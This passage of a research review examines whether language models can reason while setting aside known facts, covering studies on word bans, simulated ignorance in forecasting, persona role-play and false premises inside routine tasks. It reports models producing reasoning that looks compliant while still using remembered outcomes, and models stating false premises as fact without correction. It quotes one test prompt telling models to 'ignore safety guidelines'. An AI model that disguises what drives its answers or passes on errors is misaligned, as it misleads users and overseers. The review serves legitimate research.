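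rebound = log<sub>2</sub> *p*(word after this filler) − average log<sub>2</sub> *p*(word after the longest fillers).

Rebound is measured in bits, with each bit representing a doubling of the forbidden word's probability. Most of the models showed rebound soon after the ban. The effect was strongest with related text and weakest with repetition. GPT-OSS-20B, however, showed little rebound or even a negative value. The researchers also switched off individual attention heads in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. These components move information between positions in the text. About 27% of them made the forbidden word more likely, 30% made it less likely, and the rest had little effect.

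This is weak evidence that bans backfire. Both sides of the comparison contain the ban, so a positive value shows only that the word is more probable just after the instruction than a thousand tokens later. Any recently mentioned word might behave the same way. The paper defines another score that compares the ban with a neutral prompt, but its rebound curves don't use it. It also measured probabilities rather than full replies. A word whose probability rises by 10 bits, from one in a million to about one in a thousand, will still almost never appear. The prompts were artificial and in English, and the forbidden words were all single tokens.

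In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 2,500 questions that have an obvious one-word answer. He measured how likely the model was to give that answer, then told it not to use the word and sampled 16 replies to each question. The banned word appeared in 5% of replies when its probability without the ban was below 0.2, and in 44% when it was at least 0.8. The ban usually helped, but it failed most often on the answers the model was already likely to give. One would expect the same pattern with a consensus rebuttal.

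In Rana's study, the ban sometimes backfired, raising the word's probability in about a sixth of all the questions by his counts. This happened in 27% of the questions on which the model's most likely reply broke the ban, and in 13% of the others. More often, the ban failed because it lowered the probability too little. The study covers one small model, in a task where obeying the ban means giving up the best answer. The parallax user's instruction is easier to follow in that respect, because the model can give a good answer without the rebuttal.

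Results from full replies are more encouraging. In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) had models play Taboo in Italian, describing a word without using the related words listed on a card. Gemma 3 4B followed the rules in 34% of its descriptions when the prompt didn't list the forbidden words and in 91% when it did. GPT-OSS-20B reached 97% with step-by-step reasoning and 72% without it. Naming the forbidden words clearly helped far more than it hurt. But Taboo players still have to convey the idea, whereas the parallax user wants it left out. A model that called the stars "remote" instead of "distant" would follow the rules of Taboo but not the user's instruction.

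### Saying what to do instead

If naming a topic is risky, an obvious remedy is to describe the wanted answer instead. In Wegner's second experiment, participants who had a specific thought to turn to were less preoccupied with the bear afterwards. *A Tutorial on Prompt Engineering* (2026) similarly recommends that prompts for models state the target first and keep prohibitions for hard limits, such as not inventing citations. But prohibitions are common. *Prompts in the Wild* (2026) reports at least one in roughly 31% of the prompts it collected from software.

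The most striking success comes from a very small test. *Designing an AI Agent That Does Not Tutor* (2026) describes a physics program meant to question students without praising them. Its developers first gave the model a list of forbidden phrases, and praise increased. They then replaced the list with a few permitted openings and the principle that a message after a correct answer must look the same as one after a wrong answer. In a test designed to provoke praise, none of the 16 replies contained any. The developers introduced the principle and the openings together, so the test can't show which of them worked.

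A larger study suggests that negative wording is only part of the problem. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, asked models for answers of an exact length and varied how they phrased the rule. Across eleven models, compliance was:

| Wording of the rule (*N* is the required number of words) | Compliance |
|---|---|
| Answer using exactly *N* words. | 49.5% |
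| Do not use more or fewer than *N* words. | 39.0% |
| Avoid using any number of words other than *N*. | 28.9% |
| Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly *N* words. | 46.9% |
| Do not fail to answer using exactly *N* words. | 50.1% |

Two of the negative versions did about as well as the positive one. In another comparison, with nine models, compliance fell from 54.9% to 36.7% when the positive instruction put the number at the end of a longer sentence. That is nearly as low as the worst version in the table, at 33.8%. Keeping an instruction short and direct may matter as much as phrasing it positively.

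The word-count rules also have the advantage that their positive and negative forms require the same thing. The parallax instruction, "Do not mention the distance of the stars", has no positive equivalent. The nearest is something like "In one sentence, say which claim about the Earth's motion these observations favour". This avoids naming the rebuttal and leaves little room for it, but doesn't indicate that the distance of the stars is off limits. A model could still rely on that distance and answer, in one sentence, that the observations favour neither claim.

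## Whether models can reason as if they did not know something

If a model replies that the observations favour neither view, that single reply can't show whether the model used its knowledge of how far away the stars are. To detect this kind of leakage, researchers check over many questions whether a model told to ignore something answers like a model that doesn't know it.

### Forecasting events that have already happened

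Testing how well a model predicts future events can take years. Researchers can get results sooner by asking about past events and telling the model to use only knowledge from before they happened, but this works only if the model can follow the instruction. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested whether nine models could do so, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1.

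Researchers tested nine models on 477 yes-or-no questions from tournaments on Metaculus, a forecasting site, and told them to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023. Each model has a knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training text ends. For 201 of the questions, the outcome came before all nine cutoffs, so the models had probably seen it in training. The researchers call this simulated ignorance. For the other 276, the outcome came after all nine cutoffs, so none of the models had seen it, which the researchers call true ignorance. If the instruction worked, a model should do about equally well on both sets of questions.

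They scored each answer with the Brier score, (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the probability the model gave and *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. Let *K* be the average score on the known outcomes without the instruction, *S* the score on the same questions with it, and *U* the score on the unknown outcomes. The share of the gap that the instruction leaves open is then

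(*U* − *S*) / (*U* − *K*).

After the instruction, 52% of the advantage from knowing the outcomes remained. This share resembles λ in the log-odds formula, but the two numbers are not interchangeable because the share is based on Brier scores, not log-odds.

The instruction closed 91% of the gap on business questions but only 33% on politics and geopolitics. Li and colleagues suggest that knowledge of heavily reported events is harder for models to suppress. They did not measure how much coverage the events received, but the pattern would fit Rana's finding that instructions not to use a word fail most often when the word was already the likely answer.

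Making the models write out their reasoning did not help once the date instruction was in place. The remaining gap rose from 0.064 to 0.067 in the six ordinary models, and from 0.086 to 0.097 in the three trained to reason. An automated check found no reference to later events in about 98% of the ordinary models' written reasoning and 99% of the reasoning models'. Li and colleagues think that reinforcement learning teaches models to write compliant reasoning while still steering towards the answer they remember. That is possible, but the study didn't test it directly, and the three reasoning models may have remembered more outcomes.

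Some leaks were obvious. When asked whether a new country would join NATO in 2023, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a probability of 100% and cited the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments' ratifications, which it was not supposed to know about. Other suspected leaks cannot be proved from a single answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro mentioned a base rate of 10–20% for a lasting ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine by January 2024, then answered 4%. It may have known that there was no ceasefire, but a forecaster in early 2023 could also have said 4%.

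### Whether the unknown questions were just harder

Metaculus users found the later questions about as hard as the earlier ones, so a difference in difficulty is unlikely to explain the models' gaps. The users' predictions from the first two weeks of each question scored 0.232 on the earlier group and 0.243 on the later one. That difference of 0.011 is much smaller than any of the models' gaps.

However, the human comparison does not account for how far ahead the model has to forecast. A model that obeyed the instruction perfectly would make every forecast as if it were January 2023, which is at most about 16 months ahead for the first group of questions and at least two years ahead for the second. Distant events are usually harder to predict, so some gap between the two groups could remain even without leakage.

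A comparison on identical questions avoids this. Li and colleagues tested two models on questions resolved in the last three months of 2024, after GPT-5.1's cutoff but before the cutoff they give for DeepSeek-V3.2. DeepSeek scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204, where lower is better. On questions resolved after both cutoffs, DeepSeek did slightly worse than GPT-5.1 (0.23 against 0.21), so better general forecasting doesn't explain its earlier lead. Each model's scores also worsened sharply at its own cutoff. This is good evidence of leakage, although it involves only two models and doesn't confirm the exact figure of 52%.

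### Comparing a model with a copy that never saw the fact

Researchers can make a cleaner comparison when the fact is in the prompt, because they can delete it. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, tested Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1 on 65 decision scenarios, such as whether to approve a loan. Each scenario had eight versions that stated the person's race and gender and one that left them out. The researchers measured the log-odds of a "yes".

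Stating race and gender moved Qwen's answers by an average of 1.34 and GPT-4.1's by 3.85. When told to ignore this information, the models moved further from the answers they gave without it, by 2.49 and 4.64. When told to answer as they would have if they hadn't known it, they moved further still, by 5.46 and 9.24.

Leakage explains only part of these larger distances. The instructions partly reduced the differences between racial and gender groups, but they also made the models more likely to say yes in general. So even if telling a model to set a fact aside weakens the fact's influence and changes the answer, the user can't assume that the model would have given the new answer if it had never known the fact.

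The best remedy Christian and Mazor found was to let the model send a censored version of the question to a fresh copy of itself and read the reply. That doesn't work for the parallax question, because every copy of the model has learned about Bessel. *The Geometry of Ignorance* (2026) points out that we can be certain a model doesn't know a topic only if its training text excluded that topic. Models trained only on text from before a certain year come close to this.

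Information in the prompt also leaks into writing on other subjects. In *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026), models received a secret word that could often be detected from the texts they then wrote. Telling them not to reveal the word reduced detection by 20 to 27 percentage points in three models but had no effect on Claude Opus. Giving Llama a decoy word reduced detection of the real secret to chance, while the decoy leaked 71% of the time.

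### Knowledge that the question does not mention

In the forecasting study, one answer alone was rarely enough to show leakage. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, used questions whose answers would be different under an earlier cutoff. They tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.1-405B with two versions of the cutoff instruction.

| Type of question | Example | Answer under the cutoff | Average success |
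|---|---|---|---|
| Factual (675 questions) | Who is the US president? (cutoff 2022) | Joe Biden | 82.5% |
| Semantic (303) | What does "TikTok" mean? (cutoff about 2010) | The sound of a clock | 70.0% |
| Counterfactual (689) | In what year are the Tokyo Olympics? (cutoff 2018) | 2020 | 19.2% |

The factual question is directly about something that changed, so the model only has to choose the older fact. The Olympics question is harder because it doesn't mention the pandemic. The model has to detect that its stored answer, 2021, depends on the pandemic, then replace it with one worked out from the four-year cycle. If it only checks whether the question is about an event it was told to ignore, it will answer 2021.

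The same thing could happen with parallax. The model may have stored the conclusion that the missing shift is not evidence about whether the Earth moves. That conclusion depends on how far away the stars are, even though their distance isn't part of it. To follow the instruction, the model would have to recognize this dependence and reconsider what the missing shift implies.

These success rates should be treated with some caution. On the semantic questions, even a slight shift towards the older meaning counted as a success. Some of the expected counterfactual answers are also debatable. For example, a model asked to reason as if it were 2021 was expected to predict gradual growth in Nvidia's share price in 2023.

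Models trained to reason did much better on the counterfactual questions. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on 70–72% and OpenAI's o3 on 48–53%, compared with 13–15% for DeepSeek-V3 and 14–20% for GPT-4o. In the forecasting study, however, reasoning models leaked more, perhaps because the tasks differ. A model can derive the answer to the Olympics question from what it is still allowed to know, so reasoning can help. When it can't derive the answer, as in forecasting, further reasoning may just make it easier to justify the outcome it remembers.

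### Recalling the limit before answering

Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, tried to improve on these results by adding two short steps to the cutoff instruction. Before answering, the model states in a sentence that its knowledge ends at the given date, then recalls relevant facts that were available by then, with their years. The table gives the share of counterfactual questions on which each model chose the correct answer under the cutoff.

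| Model | Cutoff instruction only | With "Let's think step by step" | With both recall steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 39.0% | 32.6% | 58.6% |
| GPT-4o | 50.5% | 25.1% | 66.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.6% | 61.2% | 70.2% |

The recall steps helped all three models, but between 30% and 41% of the answers were still wrong. Asking for step-by-step reasoning halved GPT-4o's success rate. Asai and colleagues suspect that open-ended reasoning brings up later facts, which then determine the answer. They also asked Llama whether 900 historical events had ever occurred, with cutoffs up to nine years before each event, so the right answer was always no. Here, step-by-step reasoning raised the success rate from 72% to 82%, and the two recall steps raised it to 90%.

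The percentages in the table can't be compared directly with those of Gao and colleagues, because Asai and colleagues kept only questions that all their models answered correctly without a cutoff. With the same instruction and the same definition of success (a changed answer), GPT-4o scored 14% in the earlier study and 57% in the later one. The improvements within each row are therefore more informative than any single percentage.

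The method also doesn't transfer easily to a single rebuttal. A model can state that its knowledge ends in 1789 without naming any later event, but it can't state that it is ignoring the distance of the stars without mentioning that distance, which it was supposed to leave out. The second step seems more promising, since a model could list what careful observers had measured without bringing up the distance.

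### Opinions about things a persona has never heard of

The forecasting and cutoff studies needed questions with a right answer or an eventual outcome. *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measures leakage in opinions. Companies use models to play survey respondents, including people who have never heard of a product. The study pairs each obscure real item with an invented twin that has a similar name, such as "Psyllyer humb" for psyllium husk, a dietary supplement. The twin serves as a matched control because the model can't have learned anything about it.

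Two models were told that their persona had never heard of a real item, then asked whether they knew it. Neither claimed to know the item in any of its 96 questions. Ratings were less consistent with ignorance. Five current models from the GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.5 families rated real items with a good record an average of 0.32 points higher than their twins on a scale from 1 to 7, with differences ranging from 0.19 to 0.41 across models.

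The models could have been responding to what they knew about an item or just to its familiarity. To separate these, Lee and colleagues compared items with good and bad records. If *d*<sub>good</sub> and *d*<sub>bad</sub> are the average differences between real items and their twins, then

familiarity = (*d*<sub>good</sub> + *d*<sub>bad</sub>) / 2, content = (*d*<sub>good</sub> − *d*<sub>bad</sub>) / 2.

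This assumes that familiarity affects both groups equally and that content affects them by equal amounts in opposite directions. For household chemicals the differences were 0.285 and −0.565, which gives −0.14 for familiarity and 0.43 for content. For brands they were 0.505 and 0.631, which gives 0.57 and −0.06. So the models mostly used what they knew about chemicals, but with brands they mostly favoured names they recognised. Averaged over all the items with a bad record, the difference was only 0.08, because the two effects largely cancelled.

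The study has no human comparison, which limits the conclusion. A person who has never heard of psyllium husk might still prefer it to Psyllyer humb, because "husk" is an English word that suggests a plant. Some of the 0.32 points may therefore reflect reasonable guesses from the name. But such guesses don't easily explain why chemicals with a bad safety record scored so far below their twins.

### Playing a character who knows less

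Role-play is another way to set a claim aside. A user could ask the model to answer as Tycho Brahe, who thought the distances to the stars required by Copernicus's theory were absurd. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, studied what happens inside a model during role-play. They used 15 personas: ten historical figures, such as Darwin, and five general types from past eras.

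Their main tool was a truth probe, a simple classifier that uses a model's internal activity to separate true statements from false ones. They trained it on 800 of each and scaled its scores so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1. They then applied it to false claims that the persona would have believed, such as that a luminiferous aether transmits light.

The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 300 in-character answers for each persona. The model adopted the identities almost perfectly, but the probe's score for the persona's false beliefs rose by only 0.05. When a challenger said that many experts disagreed, the model maintained those false beliefs 14% of the time, compared with 65% for the persona's true beliefs. It reasoned consistently from the false beliefs in 34.5% of follow-up questions.

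A model can set a claim aside while still representing it as true, so the small change in the probe score is not in itself a failure. The follow-up questions are more worrying for the parallax user, who also wants the model to draw new conclusions from limited knowledge. A model might play Tycho convincingly but return to modern astronomy when asked what the lack of observed parallax implies.

The probe is also an imperfect measure of belief. The false beliefs scored about 0.38 before the fine-tuning, much closer to the middle of the scale than to 0, so the probe may partly measure how plausible a statement sounds. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that it could track coherence or likelihood. After a more intensive form of character training, the model defended the false beliefs 62% of the time, but the probe score rose by only 0.12.

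*CHARM* (Han, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses 40 real and fictional characters to test separately whether a model knows a character's limits and whether it keeps to them. In one set of questions, the model must state whether its character knows about something outside the character's time or world. In another, it gets a multiple-choice question about the same thing, and the correct choice is to decline to answer. In the parallax example, a model playing Tycho would fail if it denied having heard of Bessel and then correctly answered a question about Bessel's work.

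| Model | Said that the character would not know | Declined to answer | Recognised the limit but answered anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.3% | 18.9% | 72.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.9% | 45.2% | 50.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 94.0% | 64.4% | 33.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1% | 37.5% | 52.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 87.8% | 41.1% | 37.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.6% | 59.5% | 24.7% |

Every model failed more often after recognising the limit than by missing it. Han and colleagues then checked whether the models had used stored facts. They took cases where a model had recognised the limit but still correctly answered a question about people or characters from another world, then tested it on a related fact. GPT-5.5 gave the related fact correctly in 510 of 519 such cases, and Gemini 3.5 Flash in all 388. GPT-4o produced only 60 such cases even though it declined least often, so many of its failures may have been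 wrong guesses rather than uses of stored facts.

The two kinds of question came in separate conversations, and the second kind didn't remind the models of the character's limits, so they may have treated those questions as an ordinary quiz. Users who repeat the limits alongside the question might get better results.

### People told to disregard what they know

People also have difficulty reasoning as if they did not know something. After learning an outcome, they tend to overestimate how well they could have predicted it, which is called hindsight bias. One explanation, described in *Can knowledge of election results change recall of our predictions?*, is that people start from the known outcome and adjust too little for their earlier ignorance.

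People can partly set aside what they know. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, participants who knew the outcome gave it an average probability of 59%, which fell to 49% when they were asked to judge it from the earlier point of view. People can also be good at acting ignorant. In the experiments in *Pretending Not to Know Reveals a Capacity for Model-Based Self-Simulation*, 1,001 adults saw the solution to a game of Battleship or Hangman and then played as if they hadn't. They took about as many guesses as players who really hadn't seen it, and other people could not spot the pretence.

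Courts depend on this ability when a judge tells jurors to disregard evidence. *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* (Steblay, Hosch and colleagues, 2006) combined 48 studies with 8,474 participants and found that the instruction does not effectively eliminate the evidence's influence. *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?* (Sandberg, Neal and O'Hara, 2024) used mock trials to test four additions to the judge's instruction: making jurors suspicious of why the evidence had come up, giving them a substantive reason to ignore it, asking them to commit to ignoring it, and asking them to advise future jurors. Jurors who received all four convicted significantly less often than the comparison groups, one of which received only the judge's instruction. As with the loan decisions, fewer convictions don't prove that the jurors reached the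 verdicts they would have reached without the evidence.

The reason given for excluding information also matters. Sandberg and colleagues describe earlier research in which mock jurors convicted less often when told that a wiretap was unreliable than when told that the police had obtained it illegally. The parallax user can't call the rebuttal unreliable, because it is true. The only honest reason to exclude it is that the question is about something else, which is closer to the illegality reason that jurors found less persuasive. No study cited here tests whether models respond to such reasons as the jurors did.

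### From forecasts to general claims

In most of these experiments the model produces a forecast, a fact or a rating, whereas in induction it has to produce a general claim. In the forecasting study, leakage makes a model look more accurate than it should. In the parallax case, leakage would make the induction worse, because a model that relies on the distance of the stars without saying so will understate how much the observations favour a resting Earth.

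A cutoff date would also be a poor substitute for the user's instruction. Telling a model to use only knowledge from before 1600 would exclude Bessel's measurement but not the point about distance, which Copernicus published in 1543. It would also exclude Newton's physics and much else that the user never asked to remove.

The counterfactual questions are the closest match to the parallax question, because the model must detect that a stored conclusion depends on something it has to ignore and then work out a replacement. The parallax question should be easier in one respect, because the user puts the observations in the prompt and the model needs little more than the geometry to determine which claim they support. To answer "2020" to the Olympics question, a model must instead retrieve the four-year cycle from memory while suppressing other memories of the same event.

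## When models restate the consensus and when they let it drop

Restatement is easier to spot than leakage, but no study has tested it directly across several models. The closest evidence comes from studies that check whether a model objects when a user's request contains or implies a false claim. The results conflict. Some models assert the scientific consensus more when a user doubts it, but many will describe an event that never happened if the request looks like routine work.

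### False premises inside routine tasks

In *Knowing but Not Correcting*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 300 requests that each contain a factual error. One is for the key features of Tesla's Model S at its 2008 launch, although the car launched in 2012. Another is for a summary of the educational philosophy of Stanford's president, Elon Musk. The researchers sent each request to eight models on its own, then again with routine details added: who the user was, the desired format and length, and a phrase discouraging extra material, such as "no disclaimers needed".

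When the request came alone, the models corrected between 80% and 99% of the errors. With the details added, they let many of the same errors pass without a correction or a hedge. The headline rates run from 19% for Qwen3.5-Plus to 90% for GPT-5.1, but these overstate how often it happens, because each request had up to ten versions and the researchers counted an error as passed if the model accepted it in any of them. A model with an independent 20% chance of accepting an error on each try would accept it at least once in ten tries 89% of the time. With a single version that combined all the details, the rate was 4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 30% for GPT-5.1 and 60% for DeepSeek-V3.2.

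The user's background by itself raised acceptance by an average of only 0.4 percentage points. A length limit added 8.9 points, and the phrase discouraging extra material added 10.1. Gemini 3 Flash accepted 14.7% of errors with no limit, 29.3% with a limit of 50 words and 39.5% with a limit of 3,000, so lack of space doesn't fully explain the effect of length limits.

The part of the study closest to the parallax case varied how firmly the prompt discouraged objections. The table shows the share of replies that treated the error as fact without hedging.

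| What the prompt said | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.1 | Grok 4.1 Fast | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about extra material | 17.3% | 10.3% | 13.3% | 26.3% |
| No extra explanations | 29.0% | 18.3% | 28.3% | 34.0% |
| No need to verify the basics | 84.0% | 61.0% | 36.3% | 38.3% |
| The text must be ready to paste into a paper | 89.7% | 87.3% | 89.3% | 62.7% |
| State it as fact, with no caveats or disclaimers | 97.3% | 90.0% | 71.7% | 55.0% |
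| Ignore safety guidelines, don't question the premise, add no corrections | 75.3% | 38.0% | 20.3% | 30.7% |

Only the last prompt banned corrections outright, and all four models accepted fewer errors with it than with the previous prompt. The ban may not have caused the drop, because the same prompt also told the models to ignore safety guidelines. Chen and colleagues suggest that this instruction triggered refusals the models had learned in safety training.

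The "no caveats or disclaimers" prompt is a better guide to the parallax case. About 3% of Gemini's replies and 45% of DeepSeek's did not state the error as fact. These figures are upper limits on how often the models restated the consensus, because they also include refusals, hedges and replies that corrected the error without saying so. The example prompts also change the user's job from level to level, so the rows may differ in more than how firm the instruction is.

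The benchmark's users seem to believe the error, whereas the user in the parallax question knows the rebuttal and has asked the model to leave it out. Most of the benchmark's errors also have no consensus rebuttal. Few texts point out that Elon Musk isn't the president of Stanford, so training gives a model little to restate. Consistent with this explanation, Qwen3.5-9B accepted 68% of the premises about invented product versions, which nobody has had reason to rebut, but only 28% of those that credited an achievement to the wrong person.

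### Whether the model registers the error

The task around a false premise could stop a model from detecting the error, or the model could detect the error and continue anyway. To find out which, Chen and colleagues took 134 false premises that Qwen3.5-9B had corrected when they appeared alone but accepted within a task. The model's internal activity at the words of the false claim was almost identical in the two conditions. Perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns the words lower probability, correlated at 0.96 between the two conditions across the 134 premises. The researchers conclude that the model registers the error both times, and that the task affects only how it responds.

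This is plausible, but neither measurement shows it directly. A true sentence about an obscure event can also have high perplexity, and the researchers did not compare each false claim with a corrected version of the same sentence. The correlation may show only that oddly worded sentences are still odd when they appear inside a task.

Their intervention is more convincing. Using separate examples, they computed the average difference in internal activity between replies that corrected an error and replies that accepted one, then added that difference to the model's middle layers as it ran. By a lenient count, this restored the correction in 58% of the 134 cases, compared with 20.5% for an ordinary instruction to check facts. It also lowered the model's score on a general reasoning test from 78% to 61%. Still, a correction that can be restored this easily was probably available to the model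 all along.

If so, a model can leave out an objection it could give, which is what the parallax user needs. In the benchmark, the same omission misleads people who don't know about the error.

### Phlogiston without oxygen

An informal test of Gemini in 2026 was closer in subject to the parallax case. Eighteenth-century chemists thought that burning materials released a substance called phlogiston. The standard objection today is that burning consumes oxygen. The prompt presented phlogiston theory as proven, asked why a candle goes out under a glass jar, and told Gemini not to mention oxygen. Gemini explained this using "phlogisticated air" and a "saturation principle", with no caveat.

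Gemini also answered as if two other false premises were true. The first was that objects in a vacuum fall at speeds proportional to their mass. Gemini used a made-up constant Φ in the equation *a* = Φ*m*, although one of the multiple-choice options was that the experiment was impossible. The second was that a circle of radius 5 can have four right-angled corners. Gemini used the formula for a square to calculate the area as 100. Immediately afterwards, in the same conversation, it wrote that a circle can't have corners and that the institute named in the prompt didn't exist.

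Models therefore don't always restate a famous rebuttal when explicitly told to leave it out. The evidence comes from one model and three prompts, each run once, so it doesn't support a much broader conclusion. Only the phlogiston and circle prompts told Gemini what to leave out, and the published follow-up questions were only about the circle.

The prompts also told Gemini to confirm a false theory, which the parallax user doesn't want, and Gemini did so. A better answer would have been that, according to phlogiston theory, the candle goes out because the air can absorb only so much phlogiston. This leaves out oxygen, as the user asked, without claiming that the theory is true.

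### Doubt that makes the model firmer

*Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (Cheon, 2026) tested whether models retreat from a scientific consensus when the user doubts it. The study used three small open models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B) and three subjects (climate change, vaccine safety and evolution). Each question came in a neutral version and in versions where the user expressed concern, mild scepticism or strong scepticism. The main measure was how often the models' 135,000 replies used phrases that assert the consensus.

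On climate change, Llama's rate rose by 0.119 between the neutral and the strongly sceptical versions, from 0.066 to 0.185. Qwen's rose by 0.054, and Mistral's was effectively unchanged, rising by 0.002. Expressions of concern hardly affected any of the models, so the increases were not just a reaction to the user having an opinion.

The effect is real but modest. A judge comparing pairs of Llama's replies picked the one written for the strong sceptic as more assertive in 63.6% of pairs (chance is 50%). When a judge scored each reply from 0 to 3, the scores barely changed, because nearly all the replies already supported the consensus. Llama therefore gave the strong sceptic a more emphatic version of the position it already took.

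When a sceptical user repeated a myth about climate change, Llama's rate of consensus phrases rose by 0.133, but with myths about vaccines it fell by 0.050. Qwen's rate rose by similar amounts on climate facts (0.065) and vaccine facts (0.061). In longer conversations, with five increasingly sceptical turns about climate change, Llama became less assertive about facts but more assertive in rebutting myths, and Mistral's answers began to change too. Cheon tested relatively few questions this way and doesn't treat the sizes of these shifts as precise.

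Cheon also trained classifiers on the models' internal activity to tell neutral prompts from strongly sceptical ones. They reached 100% accuracy for Llama and Qwen but only 72% for Mistral, so Cheon argues that Mistral seemed steady because it hardly registered the user's doubt. This claim is too strong, because the lower accuracy shows only that this method failed to find a clear signal, and Mistral's later reaction suggests that it had registered something.

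None of these prompts told a model to omit anything, and asserting the consensus was the right answer to all of them. The study is still relevant because the parallax user could sound like a sceptic. Someone who doubted that the Earth moves might also say, "Leave out the usual point about how far away the stars are." If models react to that doubt as Llama did on climate change, the instruction could make the rebuttal more likely. A user who first mentions that they are writing a history of astronomy sounds less sceptical, but nobody seems to have compared the two wordings.

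### Drifting back over a conversation

A model could also make the inference the user asked for and then abandon it a few messages later. Hoffman's *Ideologies Embed Taboos Against Common Knowledge Formation* describes conversations from 2026 in which this seemed to happen. The clearest was about cooking poultry. The usual American guideline is 165°F (74°C), but US Department of Agriculture data show that a lower temperature kills as many bacteria if the cook holds it for longer. ChatGPT worked through the data and eventually accepted 145°F (63°C) with a threefold safety margin. In later messages it kept returning to 160–165°F unless Hoffman brought the reasoning up again.

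In the other conversations, Hoffman asked Claude and Grok about that day's Iranian missile strikes. Each model's analysis suggested that the strikes were aimed at military targets. Grok then both affirmed and denied this for about ten turns, and Claude added an unsupported claim where it should have built on its conclusion. Hoffman's explanation is that models can derive a conclusion that conflicts with an institutional account but can't keep using it as a premise for further reasoning.

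If that is right, the parallax user might have trouble with follow-up questions. A model might agree that the observations favour a resting Earth, but bring up the distance of the stars again when asked what Tycho should have tested next.

The conversations are anecdotes, however, and Hoffman presents them as an informal investigation. Claude wrote the summary of the pattern, including the account of its own mistakes, and Hoffman kept questioning the models until they committed to an answer. ChatGPT's caution about undercooked chicken may simply come from its developers, who have good reason to make it cautious whatever the training text says. The strikes were only hours old, so the models' training text can't have contained a consensus about them and could at most have supplied a general way of describing such events.

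### Evidence for only one side

Researchers have also given models arguments for only one side of a disputed question, though without asking them to leave anything out. Cisneros-Velarde (2026), in *Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?*, wrote 132 one-sentence arguments on 30 historical, political and religious questions, taking only one side of each. Five models answered the questions with and without the arguments.

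The arguments usually increased the number of questions on which a model agreed, and never increased the number on which it took the opposite side. In one version of the test, gpt-oss-120b went from answering "yes" to 13% of the questions to 60%. But most answers that had been opposed or neutral stayed that way. Arguments taken from a different question had less effect, which suggests the models were responding to the content and not just to being argued with.

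In *MILLSTONE*, Triedman and Shmatikov (2025) found that arguments usually changed a model's position, but not always. They asked nine models about 107 controversies in the United States. The models often had a firm position before seeing any arguments. In 38.6% of the combinations of model and issue, at least 95% of the answers took the same side. Every model tested on the full set had issues on which one-sided arguments made no difference, and four models had issues on which such arguments moved them the opposite way. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, shifted 12.2% in favour of banning TikTok after reading arguments against a ban.

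Cisneros-Velarde also tested Llama 3.1 8B and reported no backfiring. The two findings are compatible because he took the model's majority answer to each question and counted those answers across all 30 questions, which can hide a shift on a single question.

These results suggest that evidence for one side doesn't normally push a model towards the other. They are less informative about restatement, because both studies recorded which side the model chose but not what else it wrote. A model could choose the side the arguments favoured and still add the standard objection to them.

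### What might reconcile the results

One possible explanation is that models correct a claim when it is the topic of the question and let it pass when it is in the background. Chen and colleagues tested this by adding tasks to false premises. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) also tested it, giving seven models 537 false statements in each of five languages and either asking whether the statement was true or requesting study materials or academic papers about it. The models generally objected less when the user only wanted materials, though the gap was small for the two Qwen models. They still objected in 65% of those replies.

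By this explanation, a model is at high risk of restating the rebuttal when asked the parallax question, because the question is about the Earth's motion, which the rebuttal directly addresses. But both comparisons also changed what the user was asking for. A user who asks "Is this true?" wants a verdict, so the model is right to give one. The parallax question only resembles a request for a verdict, so a model may restate the rebuttal because it misreads what the user wants.

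Restatement may also depend on how contested the claim is, but nobody has tested this properly. Cheon used only settled science. Cisneros-Velarde used only disputed questions, as did Triedman and Shmatikov, and the three studies' measurements can't be compared. Rana found that bans fail most often on the most likely words, which suggests that restatement would be more common on settled questions. The phlogiston prompt is a single counterexample.

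The user's apparent doubt is the third candidate. Cheon tested it without telling the models to omit anything, and the effect depended on the model and the subject. *Pushback in a Haystack* found a related effect, with models objecting less to statements from a textbook than to those from a friend. No study has varied all of these conditions together, or varied any of them while telling the model to leave out a rebuttal.

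Even together, they might leave much unexplained. Rana's experiment included 903 questions on which Qwen2.5-7B gave the banned word a probability of at least 0.8 before the ban. Judging by the model's most likely reply, the ban worked on 465 of them and failed on 438. The two groups had similar average probabilities before the ban, 0.93 and 0.94. The ban lowered the average to 0.22 where it worked, but only to 0.86 where it failed.

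Neither the strength of the prior nor the amount of attention the model gave to the ban decided the outcome. Some difference in the prior is inevitable, since a failure means the word stayed likely, and attention to the ban was nearly the same in both groups. The groups diverged only in the last six of the model's 28 layers, and Rana did not identify which property of the questions accounted for the difference.

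### Whether restatement is a mistake

A model that restates the rebuttal disobeys the user, but disobedience is sometimes right. The argument that it is wrong here has three premises:

1. The task is legitimate.
2. Saying what the observations support is not the same as sincerely asserting that the Earth is at rest.
3. The user already knows the rebuttal.

If all three are true, the rebuttal prevents no harm, corrects no falsehood and tells the user nothing new.

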